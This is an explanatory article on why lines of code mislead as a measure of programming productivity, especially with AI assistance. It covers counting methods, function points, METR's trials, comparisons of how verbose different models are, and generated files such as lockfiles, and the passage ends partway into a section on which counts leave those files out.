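# Lines of code as a productivity measure for AI-assisted programming

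## How lines of code are counted, and why the count was distrusted before AI

Lines of code is a measure of a computer program's size, found by counting the lines of text in its files. Programmers and their managers have used it since the 1960s, often dividing it by time to get a rate such as lines per programmer per month. The measure had a poor reputation well before AI systems could write software, but it has come back into use with them. Companies and researchers now report lines per engineer, lines per hour, or the share of lines that an AI wrote. Readers tend to take these figures as evidence of productivity, meaning the value or finished work that people produce for a given amount of time or money.

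Source code is the text of a program in a language such as Python or C. Developers keep it in version control software, usually Git, which records every change to every file. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together in that history. On most team projects, the developer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review. Once they accept it, someone merges it into the main version of the project. The team periodically publishes a version, called a release, for its users. Anyone can count lines at each of these stages, and the counts will differ.

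### Physical and logical lines

A physical count tallies lines of text. It usually leaves out blank lines and comments, the notes for human readers that the computer ignores. A logical count tallies complete statements of the programming language, however many lines each one fills. The two Python functions below behave identically. Each takes a list of whole-number exam scores and returns the average of those at 50 or above, or 0 if there are none.

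```python
def average_pass(scores):
    passed = [s for s in scores if s >= 50]
    if not passed: return 0
    return sum(passed) / len(passed)
```

```python
def average_pass(
    scores,
):
    # Average the scores that reach the pass mark.
    pass_mark = 50
    total = 0
    count = 0

    for score in scores:
        if score >= pass_mark:
            total = total + score
            count = count + 1

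    if count == 0:
        result = 0
    else:
        result = total / count
    return result
```

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| All lines of text | 4 | 18 |
| Physical lines (no comments or blanks) | 4 | 15 |
| Logical lines (statements) | 5 | 12 |

The short version has more logical lines than physical ones because its third line holds two statements. The long version spreads its opening statement over three lines, and its `else:` takes up a line but is part of the `if` statement above it. Counting statements removes these differences in layout and narrows the gap from nearly four to one to a little over two to one. The remaining gap exists because the long version contains more statements. Neither version is wrong, and a beginner would probably find the long one easier to follow.

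Published figures often don't specify whether they count physical or logical lines. The software-measurement consultant Capers Jones (2014) wrote in *The Mess of Software Metrics* that about half the literature uses physical lines and half uses logical lines, and that the two counts can differ by more than 500%.

Version control allows further counts, because it records changes as well as the current state of the files. Suppose a developer commits the long version in January, a colleague replaces it with the short one in March, and the team merges both commits. Version control shows 18 lines added in January, since it counts comments and blank lines too, and 4 added and 18 deleted in March. Over the two commits, 22 lines were added and 40 were changed, counting both additions and deletions, but the finished program contains only 4. If the colleague had suggested the short version during review,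 before the merge, the main version would have gained only those 4 lines. A claim that a team "wrote" a certain number of lines could be based on any of these figures, and the count may also include files that nobody wrote, such as those that a tool generates from other files by fixed rules.

### What the count was for

When programs were stored on punched cards, each card usually held one line of code, so a manager could measure a programmer's output by counting the cards. By the late 1960s, according to *History of software metrics as a subject area* (1999), companies routinely used lines per programmer-month to measure productivity and defects per thousand lines to measure quality.

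A more defensible use was forecasting. Early cost models took the expected size of a program, S, and computed the effort, E, from an equation of the form

E = a × S^b

in which a and b are constants that analysts fit to data from past projects. Coding Horror's *Diseconomies of Scale and Lines of Code*, a blog post, quotes industry averages from Steve McConnell, who writes on software estimation: 13.5 staff-months for a system of 10,000 lines and 170 for one of 100,000. Those two points imply that b is about 1.1, so that ten times the lines takes 12.6 times the work. Managers could turn lines into money in the same way. *Understanding Software Productivity*, an examination of large software projects, took $100,000 to $250,000 as a reasonable price for 10,000 lines, which is $10 to $25 a line.

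But a forecaster needs the number of lines before anyone has written them. The Shape of Code, a blog on software-engineering data, points out that guesses at that number are very inaccurate. Different developers also use different numbers of lines for the same functionality.

Line counts work well enough for rough comparisons of size. If people wrote two programs by hand in similar languages, and one has 100,000 lines and the other 10,000, the longer one almost certainly took more work. A difference between 20,000 and 21,000 lines means almost nothing. In *Software Quality Metrics*, Jones (2012) calls the measure "professional malpractice" in economic analysis but still accepts it for studying coding speed, the number of test cases, and test coverage, which is the share of the code that the tests run.

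### Lines spent, and minus 2,000 lines

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch pioneer of computer science, argued in his 1988 talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* that anyone who counts lines of code should treat them as "lines spent", an expense rather than output. He complained that people had come to see programs as devices like any others and programmers as the craftsmen who manufacture them, and said it was a small step from there to measuring programmers in lines per month. He also called this a costly unit because it encourages "insipid code".

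On that view, the 15-line function above is worse than the 4-line one because it uses more lines to do the same thing. Dijkstra offered no data, and his rule goes too far if taken literally, because a program squeezed into the fewest possible lines can be miserable to read. But he was right that lines create work after they are written, because other people must read, test and maintain them.

Bill Atkinson, a programmer at Apple, had made much the same point six years earlier. In early 1982 the team building the Lisa, an early Apple computer with a graphical screen, was trying to finish its software within six months. Some managers decided to track how much code each engineer wrote, using a form handed in every Friday, as Andy Hertzfeld, another Apple programmer, recalls in MacTrast's *Amazing Apple Anecdote*. Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics library, QuickDraw, thought this was silly.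 He had just rewritten the part of QuickDraw that calculates regions of the screen, making it six times faster and 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2000 on the form. After a few more weeks the managers stopped asking him for it, according to the Computer History Museum's *MacPaint and QuickDraw Source Code*.

The story is a single anecdote, though a well-attested one, and the number in it depends on which count the form called for. Atkinson reported the net change in the size of the program. For the same week, the number of lines added would have been positive, and the number of lines changed would have been larger still. None of the three counts would have shown his managers that the code now ran six times faster.

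### Why better languages look worse

Even when nobody pads code, lines per month can understate the productivity of programmers who use more expressive languages, in which each line does more. In a hypothetical example, Team A writes a program in a low-level language, which requires the programmer to spell out each small step for the machine. It needs 10,000 lines and ten months. Team B builds the same program in a more expressive language and needs 2,500 lines and five months. Team A has produced 1,000 lines a month and Team B 500, so Team B appears half as productive even though it delivered the same program in half the time.

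Team B need not be slower at coding for this to happen. Every project includes work that hardly depends on the language, such as finding out what the users need, designing the program and writing the manuals. Let that work take F months, let L be the number of lines, and let r be the number of lines the team writes in a month of actual coding. Then

lines per month = L / (F + L/r)

With F at 3⅓ months and r at 1,500 lines a month for both teams, the formula gives exactly the figures above. Both teams code at the same pace, Team A for 6⅔ months and Team B for 1⅔. Team B's overall rate is lower only because it spreads the same 3⅓ months over fewer lines. Jones treats this as a familiar rule of manufacturing that when fixed costs are high and the number of units falls, the cost per unit rises. He puts coding at only 25% of the cost of software and finding and fixing bugs at 30%, with documents,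 meetings and management making up the rest.

Sommerville (2008), in *Cross-language productivity comparisons*, works through a similar example for a small control system. The system takes 5,000 lines and 28 weeks in assembly language, which is very close to the machine's own instructions, and 1,500 lines and 20 weeks in C. Three of the project's five phases take the same time in both languages, but C shortens the other two from 8 weeks to 4 and from 10 weeks to 6. The assembly programmer writes 714 lines a month and the C programmer 300, yet the C version is cheaper and is finished two months earlier.

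Jones reports the same reversal from a consulting job at a telecommunications company. Its developers wanted to adopt newer languages, but management resisted because the company's line counts made the old ones look more productive. He compares ten versions of one telephone switching system, five of which appear here. The line totals are his effort figures multiplied by his rate figures.

| Language | Effort (staff-months) | Lines per staff-month | Total lines (approx.) |
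|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 782 | 480 | 375,000 |
| C | 461 | 414 | 191,000 |
| C++ | 294 | 281 | 83,000 |
| Objective C | 216 | 201 | 43,000 |
| Smalltalk | 195 | 162 | 32,000 |

The assembly version took four times as much work as the Smalltalk version but scored three times as many lines per month. Across the whole table, the less effort a version needed, the lower its rate. Jones has a commercial interest in this result because he sells a sizing tool that competes with line counting. His data also call for some care, since ten versions of one switching system are an unusual sample. But the argument doesn't depend on his data. Whenever the number of lines falls and a good part of the work stays the same, lines per month fall too, even though the total work has shrunk.

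Counting lines distorts measures of quality in the same way. In another of Jones's examples, a C program of 2,000 lines has 65 defects, and a Java program of 1,000 lines that does the same job has 50. The C program has more defects but looks better per thousand lines, with 32.5 defects to the Java program's 50.

### Function points

The main rival measure, function points, tries to size a program by what it does for its users rather than by its text. Allan Albrecht and colleagues at IBM devised it in the 1970s. An analyst sorts the items in the requirements into five types: inputs, outputs, inquiries, files that the program maintains, and interfaces to files that other programs maintain. Each item is weighted by its complexity, and the weights add up to the program's size. At the usual middle weights, a small program that lets a clerk enter an order (4 points), print an invoice (5), look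 up a customer (4) and keep a customer file (10) totals 23 points, whether it is written in assembly or Smalltalk. Jones rates all ten versions of the telephone switch at 1,500 function points, which gives 1.9 points per staff-month for assembly and 7.7 for Smalltalk, in line with the actual effort.

Counting function points takes time and trained people. Jones, in *Read About the Universal Software Metric* (about 2013), puts the pace at about 500 function points a day. At a consultant's fee of $1,500 a day, that is $3 a point, so measuring an application of 10,000 function points takes 20 days and costs $30,000. He says companies almost never count anything larger. He gives these figures while promoting his own tool, which he says sizes any application in about two minutes. A program that counts lines, by contrast, runs in seconds and costs nothing.

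Function points also have accuracy problems. Certified counters usually land within 5% of one another, but the method has more than a dozen variants, whose totals differ by perhaps 15% either way, and Jones concedes that no independent standard exists for judging which is right. The method suits business software full of forms and reports, but it largely misses work that users never see, such as a difficult algorithm. Atkinson's week on QuickDraw, which counted as −2,000 lines of code, might have counted as zero function points.

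### Proxies, targets and cheap lines

Lines of code and function points are both proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept behind it. Third Bit's *Defining Productivity*, a teaching text on how to study programmers, rates the construct validity of lines written per day as low, because a developer can write more lines by making the code worse. Validity also depends on the concept being measured. Lines were a tolerable proxy for the effort of one team working in one language, a weaker one for the functionality of the result, and a still weaker one for its value to anybody.

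Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The count in Jones's table misleads even though nobody is trying to influence it, whereas Goodhart's law applies once people know that someone is counting and have a reason to care. Steve Ballmer, later Microsoft's chief executive, complained in the documentary *Triumph of the Nerds* that IBM wanted to tie payment for joint work to thousands of lines of code. He asked whether Microsoft should earn less if a developer did in 4,000 lines what would otherwise take 20,000.

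When people typed code by hand, padding was limited because extra lines took extra hours, and at $10 to $25 a line somebody would notice the expense. That effort also gave the count what validity it had, because 10,000 hand-written lines were at least evidence that someone had done a good deal of work. A developer can now get a thousand lines from an AI system with a few sentences of instruction, so the count no longer shows how much human effort went in. Third Bit's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) concludes that a team with 40% more lines per developer after adopting such tools "has measured verbosity, not productivity". That is a little too strong, because the team may well have built 40% more software, though the count can't show whether it did.

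As coding becomes nearly instant, r grows very large, the coding time L/r shrinks towards zero, and the number of lines per month approaches L/F. With F still at 3⅓ months, Team A's program and Team B's now take the same time to build, but Team A scores 3,000 lines a month and Team B 750, so the difference in their rates depends only on program length. If the AI writes Team A's program in 20,000 lines, twice the length for the same behaviour, the team's rate rises to 6,000 lines a month. That is six times its rate by hand, although it finished the project only three times as fast.

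In practice, F would not stay fixed. An AI system can also help with design and documents, which would shorten F. Longer code would lengthen it, because colleagues have more to read before merging the code and more to debug and maintain afterwards.

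## The same task in more lines: controlled comparisons

The doubling in the last example was an assumption. To measure how much longer AI-written code is, researchers have to set the same task with and without AI, or give it to several models, and compare the resulting programs. The AI-assisted programs in these experiments were longer, but the difference varied considerably, and some of the extra lines were useful.

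### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trial's measurement of speed is now out of date, but it still shows very clearly how a line count can mislead.

Sixteen experienced developers worked on large open-source projects. On average, a project had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developer had contributed to it for five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

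Earlier field studies had counted lines, commits or pull requests and found gains of 14% to 51%. But a developer with an AI tool can raise all of those counts without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance and measured how long they took, so writing longer code could not make developers look faster.

The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Screen recordings showed that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code, and one said he did "a lot of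 simplifying".

### More lines per hour, more hours per task

Even after that tidying, the code seems to have been longer. Becker and colleagues divided the number of lines by the hours developers had forecast for the same tasks without AI, a rough measure of task size. Developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If AI had no effect on length, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in six.

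Thomas Kwa, also of METR, later returned to the data in an essay mainly about an economic model of Anthropic's output. He counted the lines added in completed pull requests by the 10 developers who had tasks both with and without AI. He estimates that they added 1.83 times as many lines with AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), but calls this estimate "sketchy".

Suppose a task takes 100 lines and two hours without AI. If Kwa's central estimate and the 19% slowdown both hold, the same task takes 183 lines and 2.38 hours with AI.

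| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 100 | 183 | 1.83 |
| Hours | 2.00 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| Lines per hour | 50 | 77 | 1.54 |

A manager who tracked lines per hour would have seen a speed-up of about 50% on tasks that took 19% longer. This is an illustration, not a result of the trial, because the slowdown was measured across all 16 developers and the line ratio across only 10 of them. But any increase in code length above 19% would make lines per hour rise despite the slowdown. They would rise by 24% using the 47% figure, and by 3% even at the bottom of Kwa's range.

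Some of the extra lines may reflect extra work. Task descriptions leave room for choice, and a few developers said they did more because they had AI. One said he probably would not have set up his Python tools so thoroughly without it. If everyone had done this, the extra work would explain part of the slowdown, and the line count would partly measure real output. However, developers who said their tasks had grown with AI slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. The counts may also include files generated by a tool, which Becker and colleagues could not separate from what the developers and the AI wrote.

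### Later evidence on speed

The slowdown does not apply to current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
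| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip made them work without it, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. Some participants said they wrote a different amount of documentation or tests when they had AI, so the two conditions did not always produce the same work, even though the task was fixed in advance.

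In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the change in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. The first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, and METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they had that trial in mind. Still, the 19% figure is not an established fact about AI in late 2026.

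Even when AI saves time, code that is 1.83 times as long inflates the gain in lines per hour by the same factor, as doubled code did for Team A in the previous section.

### Students with and without an assistant

In a smaller experiment, length and results improved together. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, asked 20 university students to solve four short Python problems each. For two problems, the students could ask questions of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, and for the other two they had only a code editor. Half the students started with the assistant.

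| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average lines of code | 45.6 | 75.2 |
| Solutions rated correct, of 40 | 18 | 32 |
| Programs that ran, of 40 | 19 | 35 |
| Logical complexity (branches and paths) | 6.6 | 15.1 |
| Maintainability index (higher is better) | 86.0 | 76.1 |
| Total time, all students (minutes) | 703 | 566 |

The assisted programs were 65% longer, partly because some of the unassisted ones were unfinished. Without AI, seven of the 40 answers were pseudocode or plain English and another seven had gaps. Two experts rated correctness leniently, judging whether the idea behind each solution was sound even if the code didn't run.

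For these students, lines per hour would have been a fair guide to productivity. It roughly doubled with AI, while correct solutions per hour rose by a factor of 2.2. The two measures don't always agree, and in METR's trial they moved in opposite directions. The experiment also somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because the students working without AI had no web search or documentation, and some had the right idea but could not remember the Python to express it.

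The lower maintainability score is weaker evidence against the assisted code than it looks. Saghi and colleagues computed it with Radon, a tool whose formula includes the number of lines, so longer programs tend to score worse. They did not observe anyone trying to extend or repair the programs, and they leave open whether the longer ones would take more work to maintain.

### One set of Java tasks, many lengths

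Models also differ from one another. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five language models the same 4,442 Java programming tasks, with identical prompts. The researchers work at Sonar, which sells SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults.

| Model | Lines of code | Statements | Comment lines | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
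| OpenCoder-8B | 120,288 | 41,510 | 13,165 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 196,927 | 75,368 | 15,514 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 209,994 | 83,466 | 9,692 | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 288,126 | 116,433 | 56,459 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | 148,932 | 20,051 | 77% |

That is an average of 27 lines per task for the tersest model and 83 for the most verbose. Code layout does not explain the gap, because counting statements instead of lines widens it from 3.1 to one to 3.6 to one. For the two exam-score functions in the previous section, counting statements removed much of the difference. Comments don't explain the gap either, since the line totals exclude them, but including them would change some comparisons between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its successor, the amount of code grew by 29% while comment lines fell by almost two-thirds, so a count that included comments would have grown by only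 13%.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote three times as many lines as OpenCoder-8B in response to the same requests, but the data don't show that their programs do the same job. According to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*, which describes the current version of the benchmark, only about 560 of some 4,460 Java tasks come with tests that check whether the program works. On those tasks, the models with longer output passed more tests.

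As in Jones's example of the C and Java programs, the longer code has more faults in total but looks cleaner because it has fewer per line. SonarQube found 7,225 issues in Claude Sonnet 4's code, or 19 per thousand lines, and 3,903 in OpenCoder-8B's shorter code, or 32 per thousand lines.

Newer models have widened the range further. In *New data on code quality*, Prasenjit Sarkar gives results for several of them on Sonar's Java tasks, and Sonar's *How to choose your LLM without ruining your Java code* adds a line count for Gemini 3 Pro. The GPT-5 figure comes from an earlier Sonar post. The last three rows are from a 2026 conference talk by Sarkar, summarised by AI Engineer.

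| Model | Lines of code | Lines per task (approx.) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-minimal | 490,010 | 110 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 289,000 | 65 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 639,465 | 144 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 974,379 | 219 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro High | 307,000 | 69 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 627,000 | 141 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,200,000 | 270 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 High passed almost the same share of the tests, but GPT-5.2 wrote 3.4 times as many lines. A company that switched its developers from Gemini to GPT-5.2 could report a large rise in AI-written code without building anything more. Sarkar observes that models tend to become more verbose as they become more capable. That fits OpenAI's models, whose output grew almost sixfold from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but the output of Google's Gemini barely grew between the two versions compared here. Length seems to depend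 at least as much on who trained the model and the settings it runs with as on how capable it is.

These figures come from Sonar, a vendor that benefits when companies worry about the quality of AI-written code. They also don't cover the models of late 2026. Sonar has tested some later models on 4,444 Java tasks. It warns in *OpenAI GPT-5.5* that "high-volume, complex outputs" are outpacing human review, and argues in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra* that every better model leaves a team with more code to check. For Anthropic's more recent models, Kwa offers only an impression that Fable and Mythos are not much more verbose than the Opus models before them.

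### Asking for shorter code

The same model can also write code of very different lengths depending on its instructions. Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 160 times for the same small Python program, which reads data files, checks their columns, calculates statistics and saves the results. He changed only the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The first version was empty. The second told the model to write the minimum code that works, with no defensive checks unless required and no descriptions of functions whose purpose was obvious. The third gave two examples of concise code, and the fourth combined the instructions with the examples.

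Bohr measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, so his figures are not line counts.

| System prompt | Average tokens | Added after a request to improve the code |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 |
| Instructions and examples | 759 | 126 |

A few sentences of instruction and two short examples cut the program to less than a third of its length. Of the 320 programs Bohr tested, counting both first drafts and revisions, 317 passed, but his test was deliberately easy. It ran each program on one clean file of five rows and accepted any saved results or printed statistics, so it could not detect a program that would fail on a damaged file.

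The right-hand column shows how code grows when a conversation continues. Bohr gave the model back the program it had written and asked it to "review and improve" the code for readability, maintainability and error handling. He asked for no new features, but the programs grew under every prompt. Developers often make such requests, and each one can add lines to a project's history.

### What the extra lines do

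Whether shorter code is better depends largely on which lines are removed. The function below does the same job as the four-line `average_pass` from the previous section, but in the longer style that models often use.

```python
def average_pass(scores, pass_mark=50, skip_missing=False):
    """Return the average of the scores at or above the pass mark."""
    if scores is None:
        raise ValueError("scores must not be None")
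    if skip_missing:
        scores = [s for s in scores if s is not None]
    passed = [s for s in scores if s >= pass_mark]
    if not passed: return 0
    return sum(passed) / len(passed)
```

For any list of whole-number scores, the long version returns the same result as the short version by default. Its second line is a docstring, a description for human readers. The docstring helps a little here and could save a colleague half an hour in a more difficult function. In Bohr's experiment, almost every function and class had a docstring when the system prompt was empty, but only 28% did under the combined prompt, so some of the saving came from leaving out explanation.

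The next two lines are a defensive check, which guards against bad input. Without it, Python would stop with an error anyway, so the check only makes the message clearer. The line `if not passed: return 0` is also a check, but the program needs it to avoid crashing when nobody passed. Both add to the line count in the same way. Bohr found that checks made up a larger share of the code under the combined prompt, at 7.3 per hundred lines against 4.9. But those programs were so much shorter that, if lines shrank in step with tokens, they contained fewer than half as many checks in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on which checks disappeared, and his test could not show that.

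Unless somebody has lists with missing scores, the `skip_missing` option is unused generality that needs upkeep and brings no benefit. Automatic tools are little help in finding such code. SonarQube can flag a variable that nothing uses, but it cannot detect that no customer will ever want an option. Figures from Sabra and colleagues imply that SonarQube raised roughly 1,500 warnings about dead, unused or redundant code in OpenCoder-8B's output, and only about 1,000 in Claude Sonnet 4's, which was three times as long. So most of the extra code in the longer programs was not code that SonarQube could identify as useless.

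A model adds unnecessary lines when it writes a function that duplicates one already in the project. AI can also prevent this duplication. One developer in METR's trial said that Cursor had found a helper function he didn't know existed.

Tests are the clearest case of extra lines that have value. Two more lines could check that `average_pass([40, 60, 80])` returns 70, which would alert the team if a later change broke the function, though users would see no difference. When Becker and colleagues had AI agents work alone on tasks from some of the trial's projects, the agents often got the main functionality right but typically left out important tests and documentation. Their changes would have been shorter and less complete than a careful developer's.

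### AI-written code in real projects

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied AI-generated code after developers had chosen, edited and saved it in their projects, in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for files with comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and worked out which functions or files each comment referred to. They then matched this code with code from the same project written before the project's first known use of AI.

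Most differences between the AI-written and human code were small or absent across 77 measures, including branching, nesting and the number of loops. This counts strongly against the idea that AI-written code has an unusual structure. The AI-written files did have more comments and less duplication. In those files, 14% of lines were repeated elsewhere, compared with 28% in the human code, and almost all of that gap came from copying between files. Repeated logic therefore looks like a poor general explanation for long AI-written code, at least in projects where people label it as AI-written.

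The study cannot show whether AI uses more lines, though, because Mao and colleagues chose human code of about the same length for each comparison, normally within 20%. They found no significant difference in lines of code, but the matching made that almost inevitable. If a model takes 80 lines for a job that a person would do in 40, the study compares its code with about 80 lines that a person wrote for a different job. Padding might not stand out in the structural measures either, because a needless check like the one in the example above is an ordinary `if` statement and looks just like a useful one.

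These results also help explain the complexity scores in the student experiment. AI-written and human code of equal length had similar numbers of branches, so the assisted students' programs may have scored higher on complexity largely because they were longer and more often complete.

Mao and colleagues also compared the commits that contained the code. The commits involving AI changed fewer files and lines than the human ones, but developers edited that code more often over the next 30 to 90 days, which adds to the count of lines changed.

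## Files that tools produce: lockfiles, compiled schemas and copied libraries

The experiments in the previous section mostly compared code written by a person or a model. Version control also records many files that tools produce, and a plain count of lines added or changed includes them like any other text.

### Where the files come from

Most programs rely on packages, which are software that other people have published for reuse. A developer lists the packages a project needs in a short file called the manifest. A package manager, such as npm for JavaScript, then works out what other packages those depend on, downloads them all, and writes the exact version of each one into a lockfile. A colleague who installs the project from the lockfile next month gets the same versions.

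Most teams commit their lockfiles, though nobody is meant to edit them by hand. In *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*, Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found lockfiles in 81.4% of 4,859 active open-source projects, and they recommend that every project commit one. Almost all Go projects had a lockfile, compared with under 1% of those using Gradle, a Java tool that writes one only on request. JavaScript's npm adds details such as licences and funding to each lockfile entry, and all five JavaScript developers they interviewed found their lockfiles too long and hard to read. A JavaScript team will therefore tend to record more lockfile lines than a Java team doing similar work.

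Programs that exchange data often share a schema, a file that lists the fields in each message. With Protocol Buffers, a system from Google, a compiler reads the schema and generates the code that packs and unpacks the messages. A five-line schema can become hundreds of lines of Java, and the compiler generates a separate version for every other language the project uses. Some teams commit this output while others regenerate it each time they build the program, so two teams with the same schema can have very different line counts.

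A snapshot test saves a program's output, such as the HTML of a web page, and fails if the output later changes. If a developer changes one word in the name of a button that appears in 200 snapshots, the testing tool rewrites one line in each, and version control records 200 lines deleted and 200 added.

Database migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database, for example by adding a column. Web frameworks such as Django can generate them by comparing the new design with the old one. Teams usually keep old migrations, so adding a column and later removing it leaves two more files in the project, even though the database structure is the same as before. Migrations are a borderline case of tool-produced files because developers also edit them or write them from scratch.

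Minified scripts distort the count in the other direction. A tool strips the line breaks and spaces from a JavaScript file and shortens the names in it so that browsers can download it faster. A 5,000-line script may become a single line, which adds almost nothing to the line count even though it can contain many bytes.

Unlike lockfiles and compiled schemas, copied libraries are written by people, but not for the project that copies them in. Developers call this copying "vendoring". The whole library counts as added lines on the day someone commits the copy.

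### One new dependency

Suppose a developer wants a package for handling dates. She adds one line to the manifest:

```json
"date-helper": "^2.1.0"
```

The package manager then adds an entry like this to the lockfile:

```json
"node_modules/date-helper": {
  "version": "2.1.3",
  "resolved": "(download address)",
  "integrity": "(checksum)",
  "engines": {
    "node": ">=18"
  }
},
```

Suppose a developer adds a package that needs 60 others, directly or indirectly. The lockfile gains 61 entries, or 488 lines at eight lines each. She also writes one line in the project's manifest to declare the package and 20 lines of code that use it. Her commit adds 509 lines in total, but only 21 without the lockfile.

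The package is invented, but the table shows the same pattern in three real commits: Gitea's *Update go-enry dependency to v2.6.0*, Koch's *Update most packages* and Blender's *Include package-lock.json for this project*.

| Commit | Lines changed | Lines changed outside the lockfile |
|---|---|---|
| Gitea: update one Go package | 6 | 2 |
| Koch: update most of a project's JavaScript packages | 1,606 | 0 |
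| Blender: commit a JavaScript lockfile for the first time | 5,601 | 0 |

Line counts grow much larger when a project also commits the packages themselves. GitHub's CodeQL Action, which scans code for security faults, does this because, according to GitHub, users run it straight from the repository and cannot install anything first. In April 2021, Eisenberg's commit *Add the github-linguist package* (2021) added one package to it, touching 152 files, adding 17,057 lines and deleting 24. The whole manifest was 70 lines long after the change, so even if Eisenberg had written all of it that day, his own lines would have made up 0.4% of the lines added. At Jones's figure of 414 lines of C per staff-month, 17,057 lines would be more than three years' work for one person. Commits like this may be one reason weekly line counts on GitHub vary so widely.

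Eisenberg wanted the package for counting lines of code. Merging the change the next day created a second commit, *Merge pull request #458*, which shows the same 17,057 additions. A tool that adds up the additions in every commit, including merges, would count 34,114 new lines.

### How Linguist recognises generated files

GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, identifies many of these files with Linguist, the open-source program it uses to work out which languages a project contains. (The package that Eisenberg added has a similar name but is a separate JavaScript tool.) Linguist labels some files as generated and others as vendored, and the two labels have different effects.

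| Label | Language statistics | Display of changes | Totals of lines added and deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Left out | Hidden until the reader opens the file | Still counted |
| Vendored | Left out | Shown | Still counted |

Many of Linguist's rules for generated files use only the file's name or location. They match `package-lock.json`, `Cargo.lock` and anything inside a `node_modules` folder, where npm puts the packages it downloads. Most of those packages are copied libraries, but Linguist classes them as "generated" because reviewers are not expected to read them. Other rules inspect the text. A Python or Java file counts as Protocol Buffers output if a standard notice from the compiler appears in its first three lines. A JavaScript or CSS file counts as minified if its lines average more than 110 characters. One rule detects code compiled from CoffeeScript by awarding points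 for typical variable names and requiring a score of three, a threshold described in a source comment as "fairly arbitrary".

Rules like these will misclassify some files. A hand-written stylesheet with very long lines would count as minified. If a company puts a four-line copyright notice above the compiler's own notice, Linguist will no longer recognise the Protocol Buffers file as generated.

A project can correct the labels in a file called `.gitattributes`:

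```
locale/tables/*.py     linguist-generated
third_party/**         linguist-vendored
styles/long-lines.css  linguist-generated=false
```

The first line marks a folder of tables as generated, the second marks a folder of copied libraries as vendored, and the third restores the stylesheet to the count. Such corrections can change the totals substantially. In *fixing some bugs in my github profile generator* (2022), a Perl developer describes adding a `.gitattributes` file to a time-zone library full of generated code. This removed about 6 MB of Perl from the developer's statistics and left 5.4 MB, so a tool had generated more than half of the Perl.

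Developers use the labels to control what GitHub displays, so a label may not show where the code came from. One change, *chore: add linguist overrides to fix language stats*, marks a project's shell scripts and makefiles as vendored, whether or not they were copied from elsewhere, so that the statistics show the project's "actual programming languages".

Linguist also has no rule for many generated files, including the lockfiles `yarn.lock` (JavaScript), `Gemfile.lock` (Ruby) and `go.sum` (Go), database migrations, and snapshots from the JavaScript testing tool Jest. The missing lockfile rules barely affect the language statistics, which exclude plain data files anyway, but a migration generated by Django counts as ordinary Python. In *Automatically Collapse Generated Files in GitHub Diffs*, the software consultancy thoughtbot had to list five types of file that the Unity game engine generates.

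Files from a new tool can go unrecognised until someone adds a rule for them. An older version of Linguist lacks the current rules for the lockfiles of pnpm, Bun, Deno and uv, package managers that have appeared or spread in recent years. The code-hosting site Tangled had this problem with go-enry, the package in the Gitea example, which programs written in Go use in place of Linguist. The package did not recognise Bun's lockfile, so oppi.li, in *knotserver*, added a check for that file name and noted that the proper fix belonged in go-enry's own list.

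### Which counts leave them out

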